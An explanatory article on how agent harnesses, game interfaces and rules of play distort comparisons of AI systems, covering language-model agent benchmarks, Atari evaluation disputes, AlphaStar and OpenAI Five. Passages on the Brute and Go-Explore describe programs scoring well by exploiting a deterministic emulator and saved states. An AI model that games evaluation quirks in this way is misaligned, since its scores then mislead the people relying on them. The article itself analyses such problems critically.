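# How harnesses distort comparisons of AI agents on games and other long tasks

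## What a harness is and how it changes an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do things like search files, run commands, click through web pages or play a game. The model alone only takes in text or images and produces text. Researchers call the software a harness or, in some papers, a scaffold. It determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can use, what it remembers from earlier steps and when it has to stop.

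A harness can greatly change an agent's score, but benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems, often report only one score per model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. When two models run under different harnesses, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the harnesses. This problem is older than language models, and similar disputes followed the programs that played Atari games, StarCraft and Dota in the 2010s.

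### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, notes on the working folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

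The prompt grows with every round. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one call. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold, a step known as compaction. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it loses anything the harness leaves out of the prompt unless it can look the information up again with a tool.

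Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give this loop a formal definition. They define a harness as three procedures, h = (C, U, T), for context, update and termination. The procedures operate on a state s, which holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the task environment and the remaining budget. Step t then runs as follows:

1. The harness builds the context, cₜ = C(sₜ), by selecting instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history.
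2. The model produces an action aₜ, with probabilities that depend on cₜ.
3. The harness applies U to the state and the action. It executes the action, collects the resulting observation oₜ and writes the new state sₜ₊₁.
4. The harness applies T to the new state. A value of 0 sends the loop back to the first step, and a value of 1 ends the run.

On this definition, an agent is a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness, and a grader gives its whole run a score between 0 and 1. The model does only the second of the four steps, and it sees only cₜ, the part of the state that the harness shows it.

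The update procedure can greatly affect an agent's score, as one pair of runs shows. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a task that required it to move a text box in an image. Under two different harnesses, Kimi made the same mistake of sending the image editor GIMP a script with no closing instruction, which left GIMP waiting for more input. The first harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. Kimi worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. The second harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and Kimi had not set one either. Kimi received no response, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with a score of zero. The successful run was partly lucky, since the output file already existed. But the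 failed run is no evidence that Kimi cannot recover from such an error, because it never learned that the error had occurred.

### Where harnesses differ

Timeouts are a small part of what can vary. Two evaluations of the same model on the same tasks may differ in any of these respects:

- Observations: a browser agent can read a web page's underlying structure as text, which is fast but uses many tokens, or look at screenshots, which is slower and cheaper.
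- Tools: PI gives the model four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands, while DeepSeek Harness gives it 26.
- Memory: DeepSeek Harness compacts the history when it fills 80% of the context window, while OpenHands, as Li and colleagues configured it, never does.
- Budget: OpenHands stops a run after 500 steps, and PI sets no limit on turns.
- Retries: when a reply hits the output limit partway through, PI ends the run and openJiuwen asks the model to continue.
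- Grading: a grader for the benchmark CORE-Bench expected the answer 96.124991… and marked "96.12" wrong.
- Reporting: an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts scores 75 if one attempt counts, about 98 if one success in three is enough, and 42 if all three must succeed.

The examples of browsing, grading and repeated attempts come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which separates the agent harness from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that sets the tasks, records the runs and grades them. "Harness" alone usually means the agent harness. Grading and reporting still belong on the list because they can change a score while the agent stays the same, and because evaluators often change them together with the agent harness. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after the company fixed the grading, dealt with faulty tasks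 and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. It is impossible to tell from those two scores how much of the 53-point rise came from the harness.

The same harness name can refer to different code at different times. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that developers update harness code far more often than they retrain models. An update can change the tools, the handling of context or the stopping rule while the model stays the same. Two scores for one model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may therefore come from different versions of the harness if they were recorded a few months apart.

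### One score, two causes

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the score of model M under harness H. A table that lists only model names leaves out H. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single score is well defined only as a property of the agent, so attributing it to the model takes further evidence.

An invented example with two models and two harnesses shows why.

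| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| A minus B | −10 | +5 | +15 |

Suppose a published table sets model A under harness 2 against model B under harness 1. Model A leads by 60 to 50, and a reader will probably conclude that it is the better model by 10 points. The gap breaks down like this:

60 − 50 = (60 − 40) + (40 − 50) = 20 − 10

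The first bracket is the effect of the harness on model A, a gain of 20 points. The second is the difference between the models under harness 1, where model A scores 10 points lower, so its published lead comes entirely from the harness.

The same gap can also be split as 60 − 50 = (60 − 55) + (55 − 50). Now model A is 5 points better than model B, and the other 5 points are the effect of the harness on model B. Both sums are correct, but they give different results for the models because model B scores higher under harness 1 and model A scores higher under harness 2. In this example, no difference between the models holds regardless of harness.

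The number in the bottom right corner of the table, 15, is the interaction effect. It measures how much more harness 2 helps model A than model B (20 − 5), or equivalently, how much the gap between the models changes when the harness changes (from −10 to +5). If the interaction were zero, the difference between the models would be the same whichever harness they shared. A large interaction does not always reverse the ranking. If model B had scored 30 and 35, the interaction would still be 15, but model A would score higher with both harnesses.

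The published table includes only two of the four scores, so readers can't calculate any of this. Zhang and colleagues consider the full two-by-two grid the smallest valid design for separating the model's effect from the harness's, with the same task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules in every cell. Larger grids let researchers split the variance in scores among the model, the harness and their interaction.

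Real scores can resemble the invented ones. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work, Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 under OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. Under PI, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Claude Opus 5 went from 8 percentage points ahead to 30 behind, an interaction of 38 points. Comparing the models under different harnesses could hide this. Claude Opus 5 under OpenHands beats GPT-6 Astra under DeepSeek Harness by 36 tasks to 33, but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks under three of the four harnesses that both models used.

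Claude Opus 5's lead of five tasks out of 63 under OpenHands could easily be luck, because Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary from run to run. A deficit of 19 tasks is hard to explain that way, so there is stronger evidence that the harness changes the size of the gap than that Claude Opus 5 is truly ahead under OpenHands. The harnesses also differed in many ways at once, and we cannot tell from the scores alone which difference was responsible.

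### Three questions a score may answer

So which harness should an evaluator use? That depends on what the score is for.

Readers who want to know which model is better under equal conditions need results from a fixed harness, meaning one specified harness used for every model. ARC Prize built its Standard harness for this purpose. It gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and leaves the choice of which notes to keep to the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, also considers a standardized harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. But a fixed harness isn't neutral, because its design will suit some models better than others. In the invented example, two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, since model B does better than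 its rival with harness 1 and worse with harness 2.

Others want to know what a model can do at its best. For them, the relevant score is the highest B(M, H) that any harness can produce within a given budget, which in the example is 60 for model A and 55 for model B. Evaluators can try only a few harnesses, so the best score they find is a lower bound. They can reasonably start with a model's native harness, the one its developer builds for it, and Epoch AI holds that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. A different harness may still produce a higher score. Claude Opus 5 did better in Claude Code than in any other harness on two of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands.

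A customer choosing a product needs to compare packages of model and harness instead, because the two come together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ranks such packages on coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 67, about the same as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 70. Cost also matters to the customer, and GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5. The mismatched table in the invented example may be the right one for this customer. If model A comes only with harness 2 and model B only with harness 1, the customer will get the 10-point lead, although the table still doesn't show which model is better.

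### Why long tasks magnify the problem

A harness can affect the result more on a long task than on a single question, because it shapes every step and later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time under one harness and 98% under another, and that any wrong step ruins the task. The success rates are then 90% and 82% over ten steps, and 37% and 13% over a hundred. Real agents can recover from errors, so their success rates fall less steeply, but recovery also depends on the harness, as the hung GIMP command showed.

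How a harness handles memory also affects the score, because a long history may not fit in the context window. Wang and colleagues built a test harness with mechanisms they could switch off individually, and used it to remove the summaries of older history. On short clinical calculations, the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6 barely changed, though it was only 0.10 out of 1 and could not fall much. On long browser workflows across hospital and insurance portals, its score dropped from 0.44 to about 0.05, and the history exceeded the context limit in 67 of 72 runs. The researchers had set that limit low so that runs would require summaries. The ordinary harnesses they tested, with the models' normal context windows, summarized history in only 2 to 5% of runs.

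A harness can also fail at this job without visibly crashing. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long command-line tasks, describes a campaign in which the requested length of the summaries did not match the space available, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit the time limit. Someone who looked only at the results might well have blamed the model for being slow and repetitive.

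However, a harness does not always have a large effect on long tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports experiments that forced agents to compact their history more and more often on long tasks, including the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The leading closed models kept roughly the same accuracy, even with a simple compaction method. A long task gives the harness more opportunities to lose important information, but the effect of that loss depends on what the compaction keeps and how well the model can work from it.

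## Atari game scores and the rules of play, 2013 to 2021

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, with rewards for good results. In the 2010s, researchers in the field tested hundreds of programs on a shared set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. But the software connecting the programs to the games varied from paper to paper. It set how often a program could act, which joystick moves it could make, where a game started, and when the game ended. This software served as a harness, but unlike the harness around a finished language model, it also shaped what the program learned, because it was used during training.

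### A shared set of games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), published in a journal the following year, introduced the platform. The environment connects programs to an emulator, software that imitates the console and produces 60 frames per second. A program receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels and replies with one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score. The environment can also save the exact state of the console and restore it later.

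Bellemare and colleagues let their programs act on every fifth frame and stopped any game still running after five minutes. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, so that nobody could tailor a program to the test.

"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" (2013) reported results for learning programs and planning programs separately. Learning programs could only play forwards, as a person does. Planning programs could save the game, try out thousands of moves, and restore the saved state before choosing a move. In the game Asterix, the best learning program averaged 987 points, while a planning program called UCT averaged 290,700 and spent about 15 seconds on each choice. The gap is a poor guide to which algorithm is better, since only UCT could try out moves before choosing one.

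### What counts as human level

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published DQN, short for deep Q-network, in *Nature*. It learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone, with the same settings for every game, and played at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. Points mean different things in different games, so the researchers converted them to a human-normalised score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

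normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%, so the result depends heavily on who the human is. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner who had never played an Atari game, and DeepMind used its tester. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using the world record.

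These standards are far apart on Asterix. In one experiment in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), DQN averaged 3,501 points. Random play earns about 268.

| Human baseline | Human's points | DQN's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 620 | 920% |
| Professional tester | 8,503 | 39% |
| World record | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The same 3,501 points can be nine times human level, well under half of it, or almost nothing, depending on which human score is used as the baseline. The beginner's score was a very low baseline, because a program that repeated one fixed action throughout the game beat it with 650 points.

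Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record, across all the games with a known record, is about 4,400% on the tester's scale. Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%. It beat the tester in most games but scored far below the best human players. World records aren't a neutral standard either, because a record is the best game anyone has registered, sometimes after hours of play, while the program's score is an average over many games. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to estimate a few of the records from other measures, such as distance travelled.

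### How the rules differed between papers

Even papers that shared a human baseline often disagreed about the rules of play. Machado and colleagues catalogued the differences.

Most programs used frame skip, which repeats each chosen action for several frames. A skip of four gives 15 decisions per second and a skip of five gives 12, so the setting changes how finely a program can control the game. It also changes how much play a training budget covers, since 50 million decisions span 200 million frames with a skip of four. Papers did not report the setting consistently.

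Papers measured training budgets in different units. Bellemare and colleagues trained their programs for 5,000 games. In many Atari games a better player survives longer, so a program that improved early received more training than one that improved later. Later papers counted frames instead, and 200 million became a common total because DQN had used it.

Many games give the player several lives. The DQN researchers ended each training game when the program lost its first life, but ran the final tests until the game was over. Ending training games early can teach a program to avoid dying, but it relies on information that other programs didn't receive. Machado and colleagues recommended playing every game to the end.

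The set of actions varied too. Some researchers gave the program all 18 actions, while others gave it only those that have an effect in the game being played, so it didn't have to learn which ones were useless. Toromanoff and colleagues report that this smaller set changed between versions of the Atari software, and that the change explained one failure to reproduce a result on Breakout.

Papers also differed in how they started each game. Some always started the program at the same point, and others made it wait for a random number of frames, usually up to 30. A third method, called human starts, placed the program partway through a game played by a person. A full game of Pong is worth 21 points, but a program that starts late in someone else's game can't earn that many. *Rainbow* (2017) gives separate tables for random waits and human starts, so readers can at least compare scores that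 used the same starting method.

Finally, researchers measured scores at different times. Bellemare and colleagues tested the program after training. The DQN researchers, and many who followed them, saved versions during training and tested the best one, which hides instability. When Machado and colleagues ran a simpler learning program on Centipede, it averaged 15,600 points around 100 million frames and 1,189 around 200 million. Reporting the best version would give a score at least 13 times as high as reporting the last. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upwards unless researchers test the chosen version again. Machado and colleagues recommended averaging the last 100 training games at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

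Researchers could have avoided much of this by running their rivals' programs under their own rules. But training one program on one game took about a week on a graphics processor, and training it on all 61 games took more than a year of processor time. It was much faster to copy a rival's published scores, as *Rainbow* did for most of the older programs in its tables.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

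The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator always started a game in the same state. The same sequence of actions therefore produced the same game every time, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen.

Some of the environment's developers wrote a program called the Brute to show how well this worked. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, along with the points each one earned. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally tries a random action, and keeps the change if the score improves. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

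Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to defeat it. On each frame, the environment ignores the program's new choice with a certain probability and repeats the previous action:

- with probability 0.75, it executes the new action
- with probability 0.25, it executes the previous action again

If a memorised sequence contains ten changes of action that must each happen on an exact frame, the probability that all ten land on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. For a hundred changes, it is about three in ten trillion. After one late action, the game may no longer match the recording, but the memorised sequence continues unchanged. A program that responds to the screen can adjust, and its actions arrive on average only a third of a frame late, or about six thousandths of a second.

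Machado and colleagues tested the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions, after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders under the old rules but loses badly under the new ones, while DQN's scores hardly change. In this case there is good reason to prefer the new ranking, because the Brute's lead came from a quirk of the emulator that few real problems share.

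The older remedies were weaker than sticky actions. A random wait of up to 30 frames creates at most 31 openings, after which the game is as predictable as before. In Freeway, the wait has no effect. Replacing some of the program's choices with random actions breaks memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can be fatal. With sticky actions, a program can release the joystick before it reaches the edge and will probably stop in time.

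### Time limits

Machado and colleagues kept the five-minute limit from the original environment. Most other papers of the period, including *Rainbow*, allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after five. A limit can also hide differences between programs. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several leading programs had almost identical scores on Atlantis because they all survived until time ran out. They also concluded that the highest published score on that game, 2,311,815, was almost certainly an error, because it seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

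They then trained Rainbow and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under one set of rules and recorded the scores at different time limits. The figures are medians across 58 games, with the world record as 100%.

| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN does better than Rainbow in every row. But if one paper had tested Rainbow for 30 minutes and another had tested Rainbow-IQN for five, both would have reported 2.61%, hiding the improvement. The improvement is also small. Most games had only one training run, and on the 14 games with repeated runs, results varied by around 0.2 percentage points.

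The time limit matters more for claims about superhuman play. Neither Rainbow nor Rainbow-IQN beat any world records in five minutes of play, but with no limit Rainbow beat three and Rainbow-IQN beat four.

Toromanoff and colleagues also measured the effect of the other rules. Rainbow's median score was 4.20% of the world record under its original rules. When they retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives, still with a 30-minute limit, its median fell to 2.61%. The 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. We can't tell how much each of the three changes contributed, because they were made together. Some of the drop may also come from a difference in scoring, since the original figure used the best version from training.

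The proposed standard, SABER, removes the time limit and stops a game only after five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule was necessary because an emulator fault sometimes froze BattleZone, and a program could then press buttons for more than 20 hours without scoring or ending the game.

### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

The most heated argument about the rules was over Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys. A program may need thousands of actions to earn its first points, so random trial and error earns almost no points. By late 2018 the best learning program, Random Network Distillation, averaged 11,347 points.

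On November 26, 2018, Uber AI Labs announced that its Go-Explore algorithm had averaged more than 400,000 points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) describe the two-phase method in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

In the first phase, Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved emulator state, and plays random actions from there. Any new situation goes into the archive, along with the best route to it. One version decides whether two situations are the same by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels. Another uses facts about this game, namely the player's position, room, level and number of keys.

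In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes. The trained network plays from the screen and cannot load saved states. It averaged 35,410 points when the first phase used shrunken screens, and 469,209 when that phase used the facts about the game.

Critics objected that Go-Explore's rivals could not load saved states. Those agents had to play through every trap again each time to reach a distant room. Lehman and colleagues themselves found that Go-Explore solved the first level 45 times faster by loading states than by replaying its recorded actions. Even replaying gave Go-Explore an advantage, since it works only when the game never varies. Two days after the announcement, The Register (2018) reported this reliance on a predictable game as a reason for doubt.

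In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan objected to how Go-Explore was tested and how it was trained. It was tested with only a random wait at the start, whereas Random Network Distillation had faced sticky actions. Irpan thought this would be easy to fix by retraining the network, but considered the training problem much more serious. Both phases of Go-Explore loaded saved states, which gave it an advantage that a new test could not remove. Even the network's training relied on them, because it practised the end of a route first and then started from earlier and earlier points.

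Lehman and colleagues answered the first complaint within three weeks. They tested the existing networks with sticky actions, then added sticky actions to the second phase and ran it again.

| Version of Go-Explore | Random wait only | Sticky actions in the test only | Sticky actions in the second phase and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screens | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Facts about the game | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |

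The larger headline score fell by 85% at first and was still 40% below its original value after retraining. But every figure in the table is above 11,347, so the weaker test does not explain Go-Explore's lead.

The second complaint was about what the game was supposed to measure. Lehman and colleagues argued that engineers often have a simulator, as when they train robots, and can make it predictable and load any state they like. If the finished program copes with randomness, they said, it should not matter that part of its training had none. Irpan replied that a solution found in a predictable world may not work in an unpredictable one. For example, an archer who can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50 should choose the tiny one when there is no wind. In a strong wind the wide target is the better choice, and later practice at the tiny one won't change that.

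Irpan also distinguished Atari from benchmarks like chess, where people accept a win by almost any method. Atari researchers withhold information from their programs because they want methods that will work on problems where nobody can supply it. An earlier Ms. Pac-Man program had raised the same difficulty by replaying its recorded route whenever it returned to a level it had completed. It scored about 1 million points with this trick and 25,000 without it.

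Lehman and colleagues conceded part of the argument and proposed two benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and the other with randomness in both training and testing. They acknowledged that Random Network Distillation still held the record on the second. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred a single standard with the same conditions in training and testing, which would rule out the 2018 version of Go-Explore's first phase.

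*First return, then explore* (2020), published in *Nature* in 2021, presents a version that doesn't load saved states during exploration. A neural network receives the current screen and a goal from the archive, and learns to reach that goal from the start of the game. The program then explores further by random play, as before. It also archives anything it finds on the way to the goal.

This showed that Go-Explore's central idea, returning to a promising place before exploring further, does not depend on loading saved states. The 2018 scores were still not comparable with those of Random Network Distillation, because the program that produced them had trained by loading saved states, which Random Network Distillation could not do.

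### Which rules the field adopted

Sticky actions were adopted more widely than any other fix. Machado and colleagues built them into a new version of the environment, so researchers could turn them on with a single setting. Random Network Distillation used them, SABER requires them, and the Go-Explore team retested its networks with them soon after critics complained. It also became normal to measure training in frames.

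Other recommendations had less success. Dopamine, an open-source collection of Atari programs, followed almost all of Machado and colleagues' advice but did not give its programs the full set of 18 actions. By 2019 researchers could limit play to five minutes or 30 minutes, or follow SABER and set no limit. Researchers never consistently adopted the original practice of tuning settings on some games and testing on others, and some tuned separately for each game.

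The professional tester also remained the usual measure of human ability. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes the human-normalised score as one of the field's most widely used benchmarks. It disputes researchers' claims of superhuman performance, which were based on beating the human baseline on all 57 games of a common test set. It argues for comparing programs with world records, and for measuring how much training they need as well as how well they finally play. The usual 200 million frames amount to about 38 days of continuous play on each game.

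## How AI players saw and acted in StarCraft and Dota, 2017 to 2019

Most of the Atari disputes were about comparisons between programs that had played under different rules. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the AI players faced human professionals, who look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. The AI players instead received lists of data and sent commands through software usually called the interface. This software was their harness, and it also affected how fast they could act.

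### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which both players act continuously. Each gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units.

On January 24, 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each the month before. Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, specialises in Zerg but played Protoss, because AlphaStar had trained only for Protoss against Protoss on one map. Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the matches as free of "any game restrictions".

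StarCraft hid any area that AlphaStar's units could not see, as it does for human players. But AlphaStar received the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player sees only one part of the map in detail at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest.

After these matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera. MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. But on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, a camera version was almost as strong as one with the whole-map view. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than through clicking speed, reaction time or the whole-map view.

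The evidence did not support such a broad conclusion. The leaderboard rated AI agents, so it could not show how much the whole-map view helped against people. The comparison also tested only the camera, not whether AlphaStar had an advantage in speed. MaNa's win is weak evidence for the critics, since it was one game and the camera version had trained for seven days instead of 14. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) notes that the agents MaNa had faced in December won 94% of their games against agents with a week less training.

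### Average speed and burst speed

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. DeepMind published averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made AlphaStar look slower than both human players. Five days later it clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

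Korzekwa examined the recorded commands to see when the bursts happened. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa's rate over five seconds peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar's at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and main building, which probably made little difference to the result. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle while moving units individually, concentrating fire on weak targets and using special abilities.

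Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between human professionals. They usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and when he excluded repeated clicks and orders to build units, he could not confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in combat in each of its wins over MaNa. It also never misclicked, because it specified its targets directly. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed probably had a substantial effect on the matches, although it was hard to separate useful actions from unnecessary ones.

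A former semi-professional player who commented on the analysis disagreed about what the bursts meant, arguing that people can click that fast but can't work out what to do that fast. On this view, AlphaStar's speed came largely from deciding quickly, which is part of being good at StarCraft. This is a plausible explanation for the number of actions but a weaker one for their accuracy, since a person who knows exactly what to do can still misclick.

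Speed alone does not explain the wins either. Older StarCraft programs performed thousands or tens of thousands of actions per minute and still played far below professional level. AlphaStar must have made much better decisions, but that doesn't show it would have beaten MaNa at a human pace. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the games columnist Young (2019) called AlphaStar remarkable and objected mainly that DeepMind's claims had made its speed sound human.

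### The limits of October 2019

DeepMind largely accepted the critics' point about the interface. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. They set new limits in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard. The new agents then played anonymously on Blizzard's public servers against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment.

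| | Matches of December 2018 | Online games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Details of all visible units on the map | Full details of enemy units only within the camera's view |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three races |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Result | 10 wins, no losses | Ratings above 99.8% of ranked players |

The new limit is hard to compare with Korzekwa's figures. DeepMind said in its October announcement that one AlphaStar action can include selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target, and that the game may count this as three actions. Twenty-two AlphaStar actions in five seconds could therefore register as 792 APM. But camera movements count toward AlphaStar's limit and not toward the game's APM.

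AlphaStar still differed from human players in some ways. It received data instead of an image, and it could select its own units anywhere on the map. Two delays also slowed it. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action, and the agent chose in advance when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later. TLO judged that the games felt fair and that AlphaStar's control did not seem superhuman. He advised on the limits and was an author of the paper, so his opinion is informed but not independent.

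The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. TLO's own rating, calculated in the same way from 200 recent games, was 6,334. Blizzard's model gives the probability of winning as approximately

P(win) = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the rating gap into a probability. A player with TLO's rating should win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* described the result more exactly in its subheading, as a win over "all but the very best humans".

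Several things besides the stricter interface could explain the change from ten straight wins to a rating below TLO's. The new agents had to handle more races and maps, they had trained differently, and TLO had not played his usual race in December. Vinyals and colleagues tested some of the interface limits separately. Agents that had only learned to imitate people did worse against the game's built-in opponent when they had to use a camera. In a simplified version of the full training, a tighter limit on actions made agents weaker, as expected, but so did a looser one. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting battle tactics instead of learning varied strategies. The agents in the action-limit experiment played other AI agents, so the results do not show how a faster AlphaStar would have done against people.

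### What OpenAI Five received from the game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. In 2017 an OpenAI agent beat Dendi, a leading professional, in a restricted one-on-one version. Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the team game with five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero.

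At every step, each copy received about 16,000 values describing the game, such as the position and health of every unit in sight. Berner, Brockman and colleagues write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that they used this data instead of the screen image because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing the screen in every training game would have taken many times more computing power. Some harnesses for language models playing Pokémon later similarly supplied data from the game's memory.

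OpenAI Five received its information about the game all at once. A human player could find nearly all of it, but only by clicking on units and looking around the map. The system also selected its targets directly, whereas a person has to aim with the mouse. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) quotes a journalist who wrote that OpenAI Five played "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments had disqualified people for using such mice.

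OpenAI Five's reaction time was closer to a person's. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent observed it every four frames, then took another four to choose an action. It therefore responded to a surprise five to eight frames later, depending on when the surprise occurred. The average was 6.5 frames, or about 0.217 seconds, compared with about 0.25 seconds for a typical human reaction to something visual.

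This comparison probably makes the human players look better than they were. OpenAI Five reacted equally fast however much was happening, while a person might be looking at another part of the map. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, pointed to moments when the agents interrupted spells or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

Simple scripts bought OpenAI Five's items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. Its wins were therefore partly due to rules that the developers had written by hand. Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually have done better without these scripts.

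### Changing rules on the way to the world champions

OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on Dota as it improved the agent. In early matches, each player had an invulnerable courier, whereas in the normal game each team shared one courier that the enemy could kill.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Heroes | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same for both teams | Several |
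| August 5, 2018 | Game commentators | 2–1 | Drafted, the last time by the audience | Several |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted | Several |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0–2 | Set in advance | One |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Set in advance or drafted | One |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Set in advance, drafted or the same for both teams | One |
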